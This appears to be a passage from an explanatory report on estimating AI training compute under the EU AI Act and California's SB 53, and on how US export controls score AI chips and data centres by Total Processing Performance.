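| 21% | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 64% higher |
| 18% | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 41% higher |
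| 18% × 77% | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 8% higher |

The two methods give similar results only in the last row. An outsider who had no utilization figure and used the Llama run's 40% would get 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about three times too high and just over the EU threshold.

A cluster can also have more chips installed than the training run uses. Reflection used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the rest as spares and for other work. Its run used 6,144 chips in 96 racks that held 6,912, so an estimate based on installed hardware would overstate the chip count by 12.5%.

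### Why runs fall short of peak

A chip has to receive numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Epoch AI found in its 2023 study that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its main memory, doubled about every four years, while FP32 performance doubled every 2.3 years. At those rates, FP32 performance grows about 20-fold in a decade and bandwidth grows less than sixfold.

Matrix units widened the gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth. The H100 reads about 3.3 trillion bytes per second from memory, so its general-purpose units need to do 20 FLOP per byte to be fully used, while its tensor cores need to do 300 in BF16. Large matrix multiplications can reach 300 FLOP per byte, but the steps between them can't, and the tensor cores sit idle while those steps run.

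Large models also have to be split across many chips, which exchange results. In DeepSeek-V3, sending tokens between experts on different servers took about as long as the arithmetic. DeepSeek hid most of this delay by communicating while computing, but moving the data occupied up to 20 of each chip's processor blocks. Reflection found that one routine for rescaling numbers used so much of the chip that it delayed communication, and replacing it shortened each training step by 10%.

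Utilization falls when some chips have to wait for others. DeepSeek divided the model's layers among groups of chips that work in sequence, so some chips were idle at the start and end of each step. This idle time took about 2 seconds of a 20-second step. Small models have shorter steps, so they lose a larger share of each one to fixed overhead such as launching operations. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models trained on four H100s, gives a utilization of 12.4% for a model with 160 million parameters and about 51% for models with 1.5 and 3.2 billion.

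Failures stop the whole run. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected, and traced about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Reflection's run recovered from 103 interruptions. A typical restart delayed the run by about an hour, mostly because the chips took 34 minutes to return to 90% of their normal speed.

These are the published utilization figures, all against the dense BF16 peak and excluding downtime:

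| Run | Chips | Utilization | TFLOP/s achieved per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | up to 16,384 H100 | 38–43% | 380–430 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800 | 39% | 385 |
| Neurograf (2026) | 4 H100 | 12–51% | 120–500 |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 GB300 | 21% | 470 |

Beam's chips have more than twice the peak throughput of an H100 but achieved only about 18% more than the 400 TFLOP/s reached by Meta's chips. The chip probably doesn't fully explain the low utilization, since an NVIDIA test on the related GB200 reached 1,165 TFLOP/s in BF16 with a much smaller model that uses all its parameters for each token. Utilization also falls with longer texts. Reflection reports 13.7% for later training on 32,000-token texts and 7.7% on 512,000-token texts. These figures understate the arithmetic the chips did because they omit attention.

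Epoch AI's 2023 study put the usual utilization for machine-learning training at 20% to 70%. The recent figures don't justify narrowing that range, and Beam's would fall below it if downtime were included. An estimate made without a published utilization figure should therefore be a range. If the developer has released the number of parameters and tokens, an estimate based on those is usually more reliable.

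### How the EU and California count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk. The developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission (2025) explains how to estimate training compute in an annex to its guidelines. Developers may use the hardware formula, the size formula or any other method, as long as the result is accurate to within 30% in their best judgement.

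The annex refers to the chip's "peak theoretical performance" without specifying a number format or type of compute unit, but its worked examples use dense 16-bit tensor ratings: 989 TFLOP/s for the H100 and 300 for the A100 (rounded down from 312). They also assume 50% utilization, which is higher than any of the large runs above achieved. The formula uses average utilization over the whole period of use, so the right figure for Beam would be about 14%, not 21%.

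Choosing the wrong rating puts an estimate outside a 30% margin, and rough disclosures can too. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, lists indicators that require chip-hours to one significant figure. Rounding 1.5 million chip-hours to 2 million raises the estimate by a third.

For the systemic-risk threshold, the Commission counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data, even data that the developer later discards. The Commission excludes safety evaluations, failed experiments and activation recomputation, in which chips repeat earlier calculations to save memory. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token, so an estimate based on how busy the chips were could be a third too high.

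Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempts at tasks, can matter more to a compute estimate than pretraining. Reflection ran Beam's reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks. Most of those chips were generating attempts, which the Commission's general rule appears to cover. At peak throughput, all the chips together could have performed 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, more than double the figure for pretraining. An average utilization of only 12% during reinforcement learning would bring Beam's total to about 10²⁵ FLOP.

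California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties apply to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. Llama 3.1 405B is over the European threshold but well under California's.

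### Whether low-precision operations should count in full

The Commission states that developers should count all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision. SB 53's definition includes both integer and floating-point operations and does not give less weight to lower-precision formats. An FP8 multiplication therefore counts as much as an FP32 one under both.

The main argument for counting FP8 and BF16 operations equally is that the thresholds are meant to identify capable models, and a model learns almost as much from each operation in FP8 as in BF16. DeepSeek compared the two formats by training two models smaller than DeepSeek-V3 on about a trillion tokens, and the training loss differed by less than 0.25%. If the law counted an FP8 operation as half a BF16 operation, DeepSeek-V3's total would fall from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to about 1.6 × 10²⁴ with almost no change in the model,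 and developers could stay below a threshold by switching formats. Equal counting is also easier to check, because a regulator can apply the size formula without knowing which format each part of the model used.

The argument against counting operations equally in every format is that shorter numbers carry less information. If a developer needs more training in a four-bit format to reach the same quality, equal counting will make the model look more capable than it is. Equal counting also means the same chips reach a threshold sooner when they use a shorter format. In NVIDIA's GB200 test, four-bit training ran 1.59 times as fast as BF16, so a cluster that performs 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in BF16 would perform 10²⁵ in four-bit training in the same time. US export controls on chips instead weight each operation by its bit length.

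The evidence favours equal counting for FP8, where the loss in quality is very small. It is weaker for four-bit training, which researchers have tested less at large scale. If equal counting is wrong there, it will probably lead to regulating some models that are less capable than their compute totals suggest. California could correct for this when it updates the definitions in its law, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reports it will do annually.

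## Checking a chip or data centre against export-control thresholds

US exporters need a licence to send the fastest AI chips to China and many other countries. The rules rank chips by Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is a chip's dense rating in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. The A100 does 312 TFLOP/s in FP16, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992, just over the main threshold of 4,800. Its FP32 rating would give only 624.

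### How the measure changed

US rules limited exports of fast computers long before AI chips existed. In 2006 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security replaced an older score with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*. The change followed an agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. APP counts 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which suits scientific simulation, and adds it up across all the processors in a computer. It doesn't count the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that AI developers use most.

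The department's first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, scored each chip by bits × TOPS and set the threshold at 4,800. The same rule defined a supercomputer by older measures, which KPMG (2022) quotes as 100 petaflops in FP64 or 200 in FP32 (a petaflop here is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) within 41,600 cubic feet. Reaching the FP32 figure takes about 3,000 H100s or about 14,300 of Intel's Gaudi 3 chips, even though each Gaudi 3 has 1.7 times the H100's tensor rating.

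Companies complained that the 2022 rule did not define "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and replaced bits × TOPS with TPP in October 2023. It also dropped the 2022 test of how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Because of that test, NVIDIA's H800, the chip DeepSeek used, had fallen outside the 2022 rule, since its links were slower.

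APP still applies to whole computers, with a threshold of 70 trillion weighted FLOP/s. A server can therefore exceed the APP limit, the TPP limit or both.

### Calculating TPP

The legal formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-adds, in trillions per second. At two operations per multiply-add, 2 × MacTOPS is the rating printed on the datasheet. For a chip whose best score comes from its matrix units, the formula becomes:

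TPP = dense Tensor TFLOP/s × bits in the format

The H100 SXM performs 494.75 trillion FP16 multiply-adds per second, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832. Its FP8 rating gives the same TPP.

The technical notes to 3A090, the entry for AI chips on the US control list, specify most of the choices that could change the result. They define the bit length as that of the longest input to the multiplication, so a tensor core that multiplies FP16 numbers and adds the products in 32 bits counts as 16-bit.

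If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score applies. AMD's MI250X does about 383 trillion operations per second in both 16-bit and 8-bit formats. Its 8-bit score is about 3,060, below the 4,800 threshold, but its 16-bit score is about 6,130, so the chip is over the threshold.

For chips that handle both sparse and dense matrices, only the dense rating counts towards TPP. Using the H200's sparse FP16 rating of 1,979 TFLOP/s would give a TPP of about 31,700, which is twice the correct figure and above the 21,000 limit that now governs sales to China. Regulators name the H200 as an example of a chip below that limit.

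The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints these notes without changing the calculation, and the January 2026 rule on sales to China still refers to them.

Applying the formula to FP32 ratings instead would put all five of these chips below the 4,800 threshold:

| Chip | FP32 rating × 32 | Tensor FP16 rating × 16 |
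|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA L40 | about 2,900 | about 2,900 |
| NVIDIA H100 SXM | 2,144 | 15,832 |
| NVIDIA H20 | about 1,400 | 2,368 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 624 | 4,992 |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | about 450 | about 27,000 |

By tensor FP16, the A100, H100 and Gaudi 3 are above it.

Under the notes, a chip's speed is the highest figure the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. A factory that makes chips for another company may have no reliable figure, so the 2025 rule requires factories to presume that an advanced chip is in the most restricted class. A datasheet from an approved designer can overcome the presumption, as can a statement from the factory or an approved packaging company that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. In November 2026 the government narrowed these options for designers in certain countries.

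### Performance density

A limit on TPP alone would let a buyer replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. To prevent this, the 2023 rule added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies (individual pieces of silicon). Only dies with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon made with an older process.

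The rule sorts chips into two tiers:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The H100's die measures 814 mm², so its performance density is about 19. If NVIDIA cut the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800, but the density would still be about 19, so all four would be in the upper tier. Cutting it into ten would reduce each chip's TPP to 1,583, below every threshold in the table, but the buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips.

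The H20 shows how closely a company can design a chip to the thresholds. NVIDIA rates it at 148 TFLOP/s in FP16, which gives a TPP of 2,368, about 1% below the 2,400 threshold. The H20's die is the same size as the H100's, so its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 that would put it in the lower tier. A chip with that die size would reach 3.2 at a TPP of 2,605. This close to a threshold, rounding can change a chip's tier. Epoch AI's table lists the H20 at 150 TFLOP/s, which would give a TPP of exactly 2,400 and put it in the lower tier.

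Chips that a company neither designs nor markets for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, whatever their density. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card with a TPP of about 1,900, is therefore outside the controls. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, which puts it in the upper tier. The 2023 rule allowed exporters to send gaming cards like the RTX 4090, and lower-tier data-centre chips, to China without an individual licence if they notified the government first.

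### Sales to China

Until January 2026, US officials reviewed applications to send upper-tier data-centre chips to China under a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Meeting both limits does not guarantee a licence.

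The rule names NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same tensor ratings as the H100, so its TPP is 15,832. AMD rates the MI325X at about 1,307 TFLOP/s in FP16, for a TPP of about 20,900. AMD released the MI325X before the rule existed, so the 21,000 limit appears to have been set to fit the chip. Gaudi 3 and NVIDIA's Blackwell data-centre chips exceed the limit.

An exporter also has to meet conditions on supply, security and testing:

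- **Supply.** Exports must not delay orders from US customers or take up factory capacity needed for them. The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau cannot exceed half the total shipped to customers for use in the United States. For a single product, this is the same as a limit on the number of chips. If US customers have received 100,000 H200s, the exporter can send up to 50,000 to China and Macau.
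- **Security.** The buyer must screen its customers, including those who use the chips remotely. The exporter has to give the government a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places, and confirm that the chips are not for military use.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test a sample from every shipment there before export. It checks the TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and speed of connections to other chips.

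Laboratory testing makes the system less dependent on datasheets. Without testing, a company could print a lower rating for the same chip, or ship a faster chip under the name of a slower one.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Shipments to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, as do exports to Chinese companies' operations elsewhere.

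### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

Controls on shipments do not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in another country. To limit rentals, regulators need a measure for groups of chips. Aggregate TPP, one such measure, is the sum of the TPP of every chip in the group, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a customs reference site.

The government first planned to use aggregate TPP to ration chips by country. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which was meant to control the spread of advanced models and large clusters of AI chips, gave some countries a total allocation in TPP. One H100 would have used as much of that allocation as 3.2 A100s. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

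The rule that replaced it focuses on who uses the chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, companies need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. A foreign company counts if its headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The government reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media.

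Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. In H100s, that is 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832, or about 758 chips. The number is much smaller for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips:

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 SXM or H200 SXM | 15,832 | 758 |
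| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 60,000 | 201 |

The B200 figure uses NVIDIA's dense 16-bit rating of 2,250 TFLOP/s. The Blackwell Ultra figure uses NVIDIA's dense FP4 rating of 15,000 TFLOP/s, which gives the chip its highest score. Three full racks, each with 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, are enough to exceed the threshold.

The threshold applies to the computing power a data centre provides to the listed companies, not its total size. An operator with 10,000 H100s that rents 700 to a Chinese company provides about 11.1 million TPP, which is below the limit. If it rents the company another 100 at a linked site, the total rises to 12.7 million and the licence requirement applies. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities that share resources and balance work as a single system, including over digital links.

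A data centre can also come under the rule after it has bought its chips. If it starts providing more than 12 million TPP to a listed company, the owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one if they want to continue. Public comments on the rule are open until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and how the rule adds up linked sites.

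The limit still allows substantial training runs. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used 2.664 million H800-hours, which would take about 146 days on 758 H800s. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s has an aggregate TPP of 32.4 million, 2.7 times the new limit.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which US officials consider likely routes for diversion to China. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The licence requirement depends on the chip and the buyer, so a shipment can need a licence even when its aggregate TPP is far below 12 million.

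### Where TPP is a poor guide

TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, which often matters more than arithmetic when a model is generating text. The chip has to read the model's active weights from memory to produce each token. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each takes up 70 GB, which the H100 can read about 48 times a second at 3.35 TB/s and the H20 about 57 times a second at 4.0 TB/s. For a single user, the H20 could therefore generate text about 19% faster than the H100, although its TPP is 85% lower. The H100 regains its advantage when serving many users at once, because the chip then does more arithmetic each time it reads the weights.

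The bandwidth limit of January 2026 does not solve this problem, because it applies only to chips that already need a licence, and the H20's TPP and density leave it outside both tiers. The H20's bandwidth is also well below the limit of 6,500 GB/s. A separate part of 3A090 controls high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory in AI chips, but it excludes memory packaged with a processor when the package's main function is processing. Solving the problem would require a bandwidth threshold for the processors themselves.

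TPP can also restrict chips not sold mainly for AI. The entry covers any chip with "one or more digital processing units". Its examples include GPUs and TPUs but not CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run most software. The list is not exhaustive, though, and some server CPUs now contain matrix units. A CPU with 128 cores, each doing 1,024 8-bit multiply-adds per cycle at 2.3 GHz, would reach 603 trillion operations per second. Its TPP would be about 4,820, enough for the upper tier, even if the buyer wanted it for databases. An exporter checking a CPU needs the rating of its matrix units as well as its ordinary arithmetic rate.

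TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the format, so it stays the same across formats only if speed doubles each time the bit length halves. The H100 follows this pattern, and so does the B200 down to FP4. Blackwell Ultra does not, because NVIDIA increased its FP4 speed by more than its speed in longer formats. Its TPP is 40,000 when calculated from its 16-bit rating of 2,500 TFLOP/s, but 60,000 when calculated from its FP4 rating.

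The precision used to score a chip can decide whether a data centre needs a licence. Suppose an operator rents 500 H100s and 70 Blackwell Ultra chips to a Chinese company. The aggregate TPP is 12.1 million, just over the threshold, but it would be 10.7 million if Blackwell Ultra were scored on its 16-bit rating.

The higher score is reasonable for a customer that runs models in FP4, because that customer gets the extra speed. For a customer training in BF16, it makes the limit stricter on newer chips. The 200 Blackwell Ultra chips that reach 12 million TPP have a BF16 peak of 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a third less than the 758 H100s that reach the same total. NVIDIA could sell a version with slower FP4 arithmetic and the same BF16 training speed, which would lower the score to 40,000. That version would still score well above the 21,000 limit for case-by-case review of sales to China, but a data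 centre could provide 300 of the chips to Chinese companies, instead of 200, before needing a licence.
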